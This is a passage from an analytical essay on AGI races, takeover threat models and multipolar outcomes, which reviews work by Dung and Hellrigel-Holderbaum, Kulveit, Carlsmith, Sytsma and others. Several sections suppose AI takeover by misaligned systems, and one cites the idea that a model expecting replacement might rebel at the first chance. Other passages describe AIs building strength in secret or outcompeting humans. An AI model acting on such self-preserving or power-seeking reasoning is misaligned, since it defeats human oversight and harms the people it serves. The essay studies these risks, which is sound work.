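Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, revise the payoffs in four stages. They start with what they take to be the racers' view, then count the dangers of a mutual race, then question whether a decisive advantage is likely, and finally add the benefits of cooperation. In every version, a country that holds back while its rival races gets zero. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is better on average when

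p × (both hold back) > p × (racing alone) + (1 − p) × (both race)

The last column applies this formula to their numbers.

| Version of the payoffs | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | No amount is enough |
| With the dangers of a mutual race | 3 | 4 | 1 | No amount is enough |
| With doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | Certainty gives only a tie |
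| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | More than 33% |

With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs of 10, 2 and 1, the threshold is only 11 per cent. They conclude that inspectors could be far from perfect and still make an agreement worthwhile. But all these numbers are illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say only their order matters.

The table shows that, on these payoffs, counting the dangers of a mutual race gives no country a reason to hold back, a point the prose of *Against racing to AGI* obscures. Even after the paper casts doubt on a decisive advantage, a country never does worse by racing. The result changes only when the paper raises the value of mutual restraint. It could have changed the result sooner by lowering the payoff for racing alone, since a country with no competitor could still lose control of its AI or provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman do give the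 lone racer a lower payoff, but their threshold is lower mainly because they value mutual restraint at 10 instead of 5.

### If only one of the arguments is right

People who deny that there is a finish line usually doubt that any lead would be decisive, whereas The Manhattan Trap depends on one being decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first grant the decisive advantage and then question it. This is consistent, because they argue that racing is a mistake either way. But we can't simply add the dangers of a decisive weapon to the reasons for thinking it won't exist.

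If a decisive advantage is possible, it may be possible to win the competition for good. The Manhattan Trap still gives a country reasons to expect disaster before it wins. However, a winner that avoided war, kept control of its AI and preserved its constitution could in principle stop every later rival. The Manhattan Trap therefore argues that racing brings failure closer, but it doesn't show that a successful winner would only have deferred failure.

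If no decisive advantage is possible, a permanent victory over rivals is much less likely, but losing is also less frightening. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the other nations could then avoid domination, at least jointly, and might catch up in time. The reason for a preventive war would also disappear if governments knew this. But if they believed the more excited forecasts and wrongly expected superintelligence to be decisive, they might fight over an advantage that no one could gain. That is probably the worst combination for a would-be winner, who would risk war with little chance of a lasting victory.

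### Newcomers

The case for deferral is strongest when the leader controls its own AI but can't or won't stop others from building more. The same kinds of catastrophe could then happen at any later stage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the first AGI might behave well but a more powerful successor might not. A government might prevent misuse for years and then fail because the technology, the institutions or the people in charge had changed.

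They list five kinds of catastrophe: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse, preventive war, accumulating disruptions that end in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Alignment, which means making AI do what its makers intend, would by itself prevent only the takeover. An aligned system might help prevent the others, but it would also obey a maker who wanted to misuse it.

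Each new developer adds another chance of failure. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. As an illustration, if each project had an independent 1 per cent chance of building a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99⁷², or about 52 per cent. This isn't an estimate of the danger, since most of those projects were presumably nowhere near superintelligence. The cost of chips currently keeps small projects away from the frontier, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely accessible hardware. Inspectors who watched only the largest data centres would then miss it.

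A leader's AI might protect everyone from dangerous newcomers, but it would probably have to respect laws and property that a hostile system could ignore. Some attacks, perhaps with engineered viruses, might also be much easier to launch than to stop. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post, quotes a more hopeful suggestion from Toby Ord that a model which expects its makers to replace it within months may have to rebel at the first chance. Early rebels might therefore be weak enough to defeat, and defenders could learn from them. That would help against systems that rebel early, but not against one that could wait.

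In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd hopes that whoever leads in AGI will stop it from spreading. The leader would declare a worldwide moratorium on AGI, promise to share the benefits, and use its own AGI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible. The leader would then work out how to give a superintelligence good values and put it in charge before a ruthless person could seize power. Herd notes that Steve Byrnes, another writer on AI safety, has reached similar conclusions by a somewhat different route.

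The argument returns to something very like Bostrom's singleton. Herd's leader would have to win once and then prevent everyone else from competing, perhaps for as long as dangerous AI remained possible. Otherwise, a defence would have to succeed against each newcomer. Rendall and colleagues worry that early success would make people careless. They say decades without nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence will always work, although they think it will almost certainly fail in the long run.

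### Whether the leader would spend its lead on safety

The racers' best reply is that a lead gives the winner time. Aschenbrenner argued that America could use part of a healthy lead for extra work on alignment during the intelligence explosion. A country level with its rivals would not have that choice. Racers also have a good reason to do alignment work late, because researchers learn more from powerful systems than from weak ones, and powerful systems may be able to do much of the research.

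Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing leaves researchers less time to study AI, though it is supposed to give them more. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. If five generations remained before superintelligence and each lasted 12 months at a cautious pace, researchers would have 60 months in all. At the racing pace, they would have 30, or 42 if the leader had a full year's lead and spent it studying the last generation.

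But the extra year would come at the most useful time. Under the cautious plan, researchers spend 48 months on the first four generations and 12 on the last. Under the racing plan, they spend 24 and 18. Racing and then stopping therefore produces more useful research only if a month with the last generation is worth more than four months with the earlier ones. That could be true if the last generation can do excellent alignment research and people can check its results. This calculation assumes that no rival overtakes the cautious country, though the racers fear that one would.

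The leader would also have to be willing to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI stays safe as long as its capabilities remain within the range that developers know how to handle. Tests can warn a developer that it is about to leave that range, but the warning is of little use if the developer feels unable to pause. As a discouraging precedent, they cite OpenAI, which promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence, reportedly broke the promise, and disbanded the team in 2024. OpenAI was a leader that had time for this work and had publicly committed to it, though one company's record doesn't prove what a government would do.

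Rendall and colleagues question Aschenbrenner's other assumptions. His argument requires America to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then to persuade or force China into a safety regime. It also requires an American government that wants such a regime, and they find little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about alignment. A longer lead would give researchers more time, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

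A lead could still do lasting good if the leader found a reliable method of controlling superintelligence and shared it. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so the leader would have an incentive to share the method and the others would probably adopt it. Similarly, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing the method would reduce the danger from careful newcomers, but it wouldn't stop anyone who meant to do harm.

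## The case for a lasting balance among many powers

A single winner could stop newcomers from building dangerous AI, but nobody could police the winner. People who hope for a lasting balance would rather have many powers with strong AI, each able to restrain the others, much as states and companies do today.

*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* distinguishes two kinds of future, "AI monotheism" and "AI polytheism". Under monotheism, one AI improves itself until it controls everything, becoming what Bostrom calls a singleton. Under polytheism, many AIs compete and cooperate for a long time without any taking over. There could be a handful of systems that deal with one another as great powers do, or billions in something like a market. The arguments for polytheism mostly apply to the handful, and the arguments against it mostly apply to the billions. A few systems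 can meet and agree on limits, but one system among billions changes nothing by holding back.

### Why many powers might be safer than one

If a singleton's AI has the wrong goals, nobody gets a second attempt. In a world of many AIs, the first could turn out badly without ruling everyone, and other developers could learn from the failure. Engineers have solved most of their problems this way. A researcher who had to make GPT-4 behave in 2015 would probably not have known where to begin, having never seen a language model like it. By the time GPT-4 existed, developers had practised on weaker models for several years, and their methods worked fairly well.

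Well-behaved AIs could also contain badly behaved ones. Every society includes people who would rob or kill, and most survive because everyone else outnumbers these people and can organise against them. A rogue AI might face similar odds, as long as defence is about as easy as attack. Outnumbering a rogue AI would not help against an engineered virus that was much easier to release than to stop.

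A balance could survive even when one power is ahead. Suppose the leader has 40 per cent of the world's strength and three rivals have 20 per cent each. The leader could beat any one of them but not all three together, so they have a strong reason to ally. They can't wait long if the leader is also growing faster. If the leader doubles its strength every year while its rivals grow by half, then over two years its strength rises from 40 to 80 to 160, and their combined strength rises from 60 to 90 to 135. The alliance would lose its advantage after about 17 months.

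Conquest may also be worse for both sides than a peaceful division. Suppose the stronger of two powers has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 30 per cent of everything they are fighting over, and the winner takes what is left. Out of an original 100, the stronger power can expect 42 from the war and the weaker one 28. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger power between 42 and 72 is better for both. Trade and new technology would enlarge the total and make peace more attractive still. By the same reasoning, an AI that does not share all human goals might still treat people decently if it preferred a safe compromise to a risky war. But this protects people only while they can still hurt an AI that attacks them or offer it something it wants.

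Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, thinks states should favour cooperation because they know so little. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he argues that no government can be justifiably confident of winning, because none knows what the next generation of AI will do, what its rivals have built or stolen, or how much they know about its own work. He cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that went undetected inside critical American infrastructure for years until 2023. A government that did become sure of winning might provoke the kind of preventive attack that Katzke and Futerman fear.

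Drexler wants rivals to verify the limits on one another's weapons without seeing the secret details, to look for arrangements from which all of them gain, and eventually to use AI to mass-produce defensive weapons. They could keep competing for now and make a "late pivot" to cooperation. He expects AI to make software secure first, then make verification trustworthy, then expand manufacturing. Only after that could states deploy defences on an overwhelming scale, and until then the balance would rest largely on each side's doubts about its chances. Drexler admits that governments may mistake one another's hedging for aggression, so those doubts could also cause a war.

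### One system or many

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the task of estimating whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future the "polarity problem". They tentatively prefer several. In their thought experiment, each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of AGIs survives, about a tenth will be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer in the second case, because they would have powerful advocates and could gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

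This assumes that each system succeeds or fails independently, and that people are protected if at least a tenth of the systems are friendly. The table varies both assumptions for a population of fifty systems.

| Chance that | One system | Fifty independent systems | Fifty systems that succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one system is aligned | 10% | 99.5% | 10% |
| At least a fifth of the systems are aligned | 10% | About 2% | 10% |

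If one aligned system is enough, and each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of producing one, fifty independent attempts are almost certain to succeed, because the chance that all fifty fail is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. But if every developer uses the same training method, and it works either for all of them or for none, fifty systems are no safer than one. The truth is probably somewhere in between. If there were an 80 per cent chance that a shared method decided all fifty outcomes, and a 20 per cent chance that the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one aligned system would be about 28 per cent. Developers have a great deal in common, since they train on much of the same text and copy whatever works for their competitors. Copies of the same model count as a single attempt, even if there are a million of them.

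The bottom row is less favourable to a balance. If people need at least a fifth of the systems to be aligned, a large population of independent systems almost guarantees failure, because only about a tenth of them will be aligned. A single system would still have a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that people need a "critical mass" of aligned systems, but nobody knows how large that is. They also acknowledge that AIs might fight long wars in which people died as bystanders. If such wars were likely enough, it would be safer to gamble on one AI.

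Preferring several superintelligences doesn't make them likely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the outcome as a race between an attack by the first AGI and a defence by the second. In the simplest version, only one survives if

time to attack < lag + time to defend

where the lag is how much later the second AGI begins its development. The time an AGI takes to become capable of attack or defence cancels out, because the model assumes that it is the same for both. In one of their examples, the lag averages 15 units of time, an attack takes 30 and a defence 3, and the chance of a single survivor is about 0.3 per cent. With a lag of 60 and an attack time of 6, a single survivor is almost certain.

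They make a provisional case that an attack would probably take less time than either the defence or the lag, so the outcome they prefer is not the most likely one under their model. An attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed, so the defender has to find nearly all the weaknesses. With enough investment the defender may manage this, which could shift the advantage to defence. More AGI projects would also shorten the lag, though followers who hurried to catch up would have less time to check their own systems. The model treats any rival without a defence as helpless, which leaves out the nuclear weapons of the state behind that rival.

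### Copying a rival's strategy

Even if several AIs survived, the ones that worked for people might gradually lose influence. The main reason to expect otherwise is the "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds, roughly, that people with aligned AI can copy whatever a rival AI does to gain influence. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith (2025) credits the assumption to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who set it out in 2019. An AI that wants only to make paperclips first has to earn money, do research and protect itself, and an AI that works for people can do all of this equally well. The two differ only in how they finally use their resources.

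Suppose AIs with alien goals control 1 per cent of the world's resources, and people with aligned AI control the other 99. People could divide into 99 groups, each as strong as the alien AIs and following the same strategy. By symmetry, every group should expect the same result, so people should keep about 99 per cent of the total. They can gather resources that are useful for almost anything and decide later what they want from the future. Keeping eight billion people alive in the meantime would take extra resources, but only a small share of what a very rich civilisation has.

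If developers can't align AI, people will have no aligned AIs with which to copy the alien AIs' strategies. The argument also assumes that the alien AIs can't kill everyone else, perhaps after building up their strength in secret. And people could not copy every strategy. An AI that needed no living things could threaten to release a plague unless it received half the world, and people could not credibly make the same threat. A rival could also manipulate the people whom the aligned AIs serve instead of defeating those AIs. Finally, the alien AIs could gain influence by being more patient. If they hold 1 per cent of the world's resources and invest all of it in the distant future, while people invest only a tenth of theirs, the AIs account for about 9 per cent of that investment.

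### Competition without a villain

Strategy-stealing works only if having good values puts an actor at little competitive disadvantage. Critics of polytheism believe that in a sufficiently competitive world the disadvantage would be large. They think that whatever competes best will displace what people value, without anyone intending it or any single disaster causing it.

Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagines human minds that run on computers and can copy themselves, so the most productive could soon outnumber the rest. In one scenario, minds that spend time on enjoyment lose out to minds that only work. In another, minds replace their mental functions one by one with standard software that works better, until no conscious being is left. Civilisation would become more intelligent and productive, but nobody would be left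 to benefit. Bostrom presents these as possibilities to challenge the assumption that evolution tends towards something worthwhile. He argues that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits evolution favours, and that a singleton could carry it out.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied evolutionary theory to AI itself in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and some variants that leave more descendants than others. AI meets these conditions because developers produce many models, build new ones from old ones, and drop those that don't sell. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's argument, uses "selfish" for any trait that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI behaves selfishly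 when it helps its developers build a more intelligent successor that is harder to understand, even if it does exactly what they asked.

However, people have bred animals selectively for thousands of years, and dogs are fairly obedient. If customers and governments choose which AIs survive, they could select for obedience too. The evolutionary argument therefore holds only if competition is so intense that everyone must choose the system that performs better, even when it is less obedient. That might well be true of armies at war, but it's less obviously true of a family choosing an assistant.

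Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* discusses whether the agricultural revolution was an example of a future that nobody chose. Early farmers in many places seem to have been less healthy than foragers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farming populations grew and spread whether or not anyone preferred the result. This shows how competition can produce an outcome nobody chose, but it is a poor example of catastrophe, because cities, writing and modern medicine eventually followed. The beneficiaries were also human, whereas the beneficiaries of competition among AIs might not be.

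### How people could lose influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen through ordinary institutions, even if AI improves gradually and never plots against anyone. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because those systems could not work without people. Even when citizens don't vote, strike or boycott, governments need taxpayers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI can replace people in those roles, institutions could neglect people and still prosper.

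Kulveit and colleagues start with the economy. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying coffee, and their customers buy it with money earned from other work. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages stop paying for most of what the economy produces. Firms that insist on human supervision lose business to firms that don't. Employers must pay taxes and minimum wages for people but nothing comparable for AI. Students stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes people even less competitive.

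In the milder outcome, people are richer than today, perhaps through share ownership or a universal income, but they make an ever smaller fraction of economic decisions. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks prosperous.

States might change in a similar way. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens, and AI would give it new ways to influence their beliefs and behaviour. In culture, machines could replace people as artists and even companions. Beliefs that ruin their holders have tended to die out with them, but this check would weaken if AI systems created and passed on much of the culture. Each change could also speed up the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend the money on lobbying and advertising, win looser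 rules, and replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop these changes, and that making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they combine gradual human disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. That combination is open to doubt, because mass unemployment would give voters a strong reason to tax or restrict AI while their votes still counted. A state that can do without its citizens' labour also does not have to abandon them. Norway has stayed democratic despite enormous oil revenues, though it was already a democracy when it found the oil. Countries with strong institutions might therefore fare better, provided they decided how to share the income from AI before they depended on it.

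The scenario also exposes a gap in the strategy-stealing argument. Strategy-stealing only preserves shares that people already have. Someone with a large portfolio and a loyal AI adviser could probably keep up with any other investor, but most people's share of the economy is their wages. Someone who owns little else would have almost nothing to preserve once AI could do the same work for less. Governments could give everyone a stake before then, but advances in alignment would not make them do so.

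### Values that compete better than ours

Carlsmith agrees that people won't be able to compete as workers, but he separates the work from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children benefit. AIs might likewise do all the work on behalf of human values. Carlsmith then asks whether those values could survive competition even if engineers had solved alignment.

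He thinks writers often confuse two kinds of harmful competition. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so they share an interest in an agreement, and better technology might help them make one. He is more worried about rivals that compete better because of what they value. His example is a "locust", which only wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An AI that wanted to make paperclips would not burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A locust would, and asking it to agree to stop would be pointless because burning resources is what it wants.

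The problem also takes more familiar forms. People who refuse to lie or exploit others, or who stop to consider whether their plans are good, may lose to rivals who do neither. Someone who comes to value money or power for its own sake may gain an advantage over someone who wants it for something else. Competition could therefore push ordinary values toward those of the locusts, even if there were no locusts at the start.

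Carlsmith concedes that the example is "a little cheat-sy", since he can pick the most threatening rival from all possible value systems. Competition might never produce it. He also suggests that a locust civilisation might be less bleak than it sounds, because it would need great intelligence to build spaceships and win wars, and such minds might be conscious. They might also cooperate and make friends. A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values* objects that a sufficiently capable AI could do both purely as a strategy, which would not be real friendship.

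Much also depends on whether locusts could take what others already had. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that space warfare favours the defender, and so that leaving locusts entirely alone would lose only about a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about this.

### Agreements that limit competition

Actors who care about the distant future can also compete hard now and enjoy the results later. How well this works depends on how much they must spend along the way. Suppose two powers start out equal and earn 10 per cent a year on their wealth. One reinvests everything, and the other spends a tenth of its earnings on its people, so it grows by 9 per cent a year. After 100 years, the first is about 2.5 times as large as the second, and after 500 years, about 96 times as large. But if the second spends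 only a thousandth of its earnings, the first is only about 5 per cent larger after 500 years. A power with good values can therefore nearly keep pace if the things its people care about come to cost little compared with the whole economy.

AIs may also be able to keep their goals fixed and pass them on exactly to their successors. Competition could then change their tactics without changing their goals, and the values present at the start would last. That would be good if people's values had a large share at the start.

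The law already limits some kinds of competition. A factory owner who refuses to employ children can stay in business because the law forbids competitors from employing them too. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require many such limits, at least against locusts. States might ban the creation of certain kinds of mind, for example, or restrict military build-ups and the settlement of space. Somebody would have to enforce these limits everywhere, and a body strong enough to do so could become tyrannical or suppress every new idea. Carlsmith finds both dangers frightening and does not claim to know the right mixture of freedom and control.

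AIs might need less outside enforcement than people do if they could make promises they could not break. Human governments find this very hard. In the example of the two powers, the stronger might accept 65 out of 100 today, but if it expected to be much stronger in ten years, it would probably demand more then. The weaker power knows this, so it might prefer to fight at once. Two AIs could perhaps avoid this problem by handing their resources to a successor they had designed together, whose goals combined theirs in agreed proportions. Each would have to check that the successor had those goals.

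Once the successor was in charge, competition between the two sides would no longer wear away what either valued. But the successor would also be the only power left, which makes it a singleton by Bostrom's definition, though one created by a bargain instead of a conquest. A balance among many powers might therefore be a temporary stage on the way to a single order.

How well people fared would depend greatly on how strong they were when the AIs made the bargain. If people still controlled 99 per cent of the world's resources, they could probably secure most of what they wanted. If they had already lost their influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, the bargain could make that loss permanent. They would also need to be very sure that the AIs negotiating for them had understood their wishes, because nobody could correct a mistake once the bargain was unbreakable.

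### What past balances suggest

Human powers have often merged without such promises. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 states. Around seven now cover most of that territory, and nearly all of them belong to the European Union and NATO. Some of the consolidation came through war, notably under Napoleon and Prussia, and some through consent. But nobody has united all of Europe for long, although Napoleon and Hitler both tried. Europe still has a system of states, though they are fewer and larger than in 1648. Worldwide, the number of states has risen since 1945.

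People have also been too quick to predict the end of a balance. In 1951, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseen occurred, the century would end with human extinction, a collapse into barbarism, or a world government with a monopoly on the major weapons. None of these happened. The Soviet Union broke up without a nuclear war, and the United States became by far the strongest country without disarming the others. Russell underestimated how long hostile nuclear powers could avoid a war. Still, half a century of survival is weak evidence that a balance could last indefinitely, even as new weapons are invented.

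Europe may be a misleading example. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), by the political scientist William Wohlforth and co-authors, looks beyond Europe in eight case studies spanning more than 2,000 years and finds no general tendency towards balance. Single powers often came to dominate, as Assyria did in the ancient Near East, Rome in the Mediterranean and Qin in China. Threatened states frequently failed to unite in time because each hoped that others would do the resisting or recognised the danger too late. Where no power became dominant, the main reason was often something other than a successful alliance.

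Wohlforth and his co-authors put more weight on whether a conqueror could administer what it had taken, and on whether new powers could enter from outside the system. Both would probably be weaker obstacles to conquest in a world of advanced AI. An empire run by copies of one obedient AI might have few of the corrupt governors and rebellious generals that troubled Rome, and an international system that already covers the whole planet has no outsiders left to enter it. Nuclear weapons make conquest harder, however, because a defeated rival could destroy the conqueror's capital within an hour, a threat no ancient conqueror faced.

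## Whether a lead in AI grows or fades

A balance among several powers is hard to keep if the strongest also grows fastest. In most industries, followers grow faster than the leader because they copy its discoveries and skip its failed experiments. AI could be an exception if having the best AI brings in the money, data and research needed to build the next one.

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) works out when economic feedback would make an early lead in AI widen instead of fade. He calls such a regime "decisive economic advantage". The term claims less than Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" because it is about wealth.

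### Three gaps between two economies

Sytsma models a leader and a follower, each a country or a bloc, and three gaps between them. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap is how much more work the leader gives to AI, and the hardware gap is how much more the leader has in chips, data centres and electricity. He measures all three in natural logarithms, so a gap of 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much as the follower, and a gap of 4.6 means about 100 times as much. AI in the model can do any job that a person can, so a shortage of workers never limits an economy.

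The leader begins with a head start. Once that has faded, the gaps change each year according to three equations:

change in technology gap = (λx × technology gap) + (β × deployment gap)

change in deployment gap = (λz × deployment gap) + (ρ × technology gap) − hardware penalty

change in hardware gap = (λh × hardware gap) + (μ × income gap)

The three λs describe how each gap would change by itself. If λx is −0.14, copying halves the technology gap in about five years. If λx is positive, the gap grows because better AI helps the leader build better AI. β measures learning by doing, in which a country that uses more AI gathers more data and experience for improving it. ρ measures how strongly better technology speeds up adoption, and μ measures how much of any extra income goes into hardware. The penalty applies when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, and then only the AI that the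 leader has the chips to run helps improve its technology.

When hardware is plentiful, a lead feeds itself if either of these conditions holds:

λx + λz > 0, or β × ρ > λx × λz

Sytsma assumes that λz is always negative, because other countries gradually adopt AI too. If λx is positive, the right-hand side of the second condition is negative, so even a tiny lead grows. If λx is also negative, the outcome depends on whether learning and adoption are strong enough to overcome copying. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps are the same size, and each would shrink by 20 per cent a year on its own. If each gap also adds 10 per cent of its size to the other each year, both shrink by 10 per cent a year. If each adds 30 per cent, both grow by 10 per cent a year, even without AI improving itself.

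A shortage of chips slows the leader but doesn't necessarily stop its lead from growing. The leader can spend its higher income on hardware, run more AI on it, learn from the experience and earn even more. If investment responds quickly, the lead grows despite the shortage when β × μ > λx × (λh + μ). Slow investment also delays the leader, but when hardware is plentiful it can't turn a widening technology gap into a shrinking one.

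### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. He ran the model 4,000 times, with head starts of 3 to 24 months, and simulated 20 years in each run. The two economies converged in about 20 per cent of the runs, however long the head start. A longer head start mainly widened the final gap. The table gives the share of runs in which the leader had 100 times the follower's income within 20 years.

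| Head start | Investment responds quickly | Investment responds slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to get that far ahead in 20 years. In the other runs where the gap was growing, the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower at the end. A lead can therefore reinforce itself for two decades without becoming decisive.

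Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 per cent had a positive λx, which is Sytsma's test for an intelligence explosion. On average, these runs took about ten years to reach that gap. In nearly all the others, the leader got ahead by reinvesting its income in hardware.

Sytsma then let the follower in these extreme runs respond once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure for the rest of the run. The strongest version averted a 100-fold gap in 92.8 per cent of the runs without an explosion, but in only 11.5 per cent of those with one. The latter rose to about a quarter if the follower acted well before the fivefold mark. A gentler policy of keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets averted the gap in 19.3 per cent of the runs without an explosion and 0.8 per cent of those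 with one.

A follower may not be able to deny the leader very much in practice. At present the United States leads, and it is the one restricting chip exports to China. China's dominance in refining rare earths and gallium gives it some similar leverage, but probably not enough to stop American companies from building data centres.

### Why these percentages are not forecasts

Sytsma drew λx uniformly from between −0.30 and 0.50. Positive values, which make technology self-reinforcing, cover 62.5 per cent of that range, so given his other ranges, about that share of the runs were bound to diverge before the simulation began. At most about 37.5 per cent of the runs could have converged, and roughly half of those did.

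The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on generous guesses. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast, which adds 3 × 1.4 to the rate. He then assumes, for simplicity, that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader. Multiplying the added growth by these two fractions gives 0.53, which he rounds down. If only a tenth of the extra speed stayed with the leader, the limit would be 0.21.

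We can partly correct for the range of λx used in the simulations. The random draws should have produced about 2,500 runs with a positive λx and 1,500 without. A 100-fold gap appeared in about 78 per cent of the runs with a positive λx and 5 per cent of the others. Someone who thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that λx is positive should therefore expect a 100-fold gap about 13 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent across all the simulations. The result depends mostly on λx, and we can't learn its value from the simulations.

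The model also keeps every parameter constant for 20 years, so copying doesn't speed up as the gap widens, even though a follower that is further behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if it did speed up, some leads that grow without limit in the model would instead settle at a very large size. He assumes that AI does what its operators want, so the simulations leave out cases in which the leader loses control of it.

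The report's introductory summary says that falling behind is "essentially permanent" once the feedback takes hold. Its conclusion says instead that regimes can shift and that rivals can in principle contest the advantage. The later claim is easier to defend, because a 20-year simulation with fixed parameters is little evidence about the following century.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson approaches the same question with simpler arithmetic in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If two economies both grow at 3 per cent a year, their relative size never changes. Davidson expects AGI to alter this because an economy could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would then produce more output. In his formula an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

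Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the starting size, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output and initially grows at 3 per cent a year, so that a bloc with the other 40 per cent initially grows at 2 per cent. After 30 years, the larger bloc has grown tenfold and the smaller one 2.5-fold, which gives the larger one 86 per cent of their combined output. Three years later, its share is 98 per cent. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

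The formula makes the larger bloc's economy infinite after 33⅓ years, which is impossible. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines growth of this kind in AI research and finds it harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Such growth requires the time for each trip around the feedback loop to fall rapidly towards zero. Robot factories would presumably face the same obstacle, since each takes some time to build the next. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and a larger economy could still pull away, but more slowly, giving rivals longer to copy it.

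Trade also makes it harder for one country to pull away. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if everyone else traded together, they would be the larger bloc and would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or alliance needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, which America and its allies already have. He thinks America might pass half alone, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give America about 70 per cent. He presumably means an eightfold rise in the ratio of America's output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, since a share of a quarter can't rise eightfold.

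But no country makes everything it needs. Without trade, America would have to reproduce the work of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Davidson replies that if a sudden break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would keep its share of total output and could still outgrow the others. If economies were doubling every year or faster, a government might think the loss worthwhile.

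Davidson finds copying a much stronger objection. Foreign companies can take apart any robot that America sells, and foreign AI developers can train their models on the answers of any American system they can pay to use. American AI would also be most valuable where it has factories and workers to direct, and most of those are abroad. An American system might teach a German company to build self-replicating robots in Germany, and the next generation of robots would then be German too. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales by American companies. Davidson thinks a leader could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to block copying, perhaps by an alliance that excluded authoritarian countries or by a small group that had seized power.

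A single company would find it harder to overtake the rest of the world. Davidson imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machinery, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's machinery doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But he had estimated that doubling would take about a year just after AGI. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years, and it would probably have lost its monopoly by then. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible, because an intelligence explosion might come first.

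### Making a lead permanent in space

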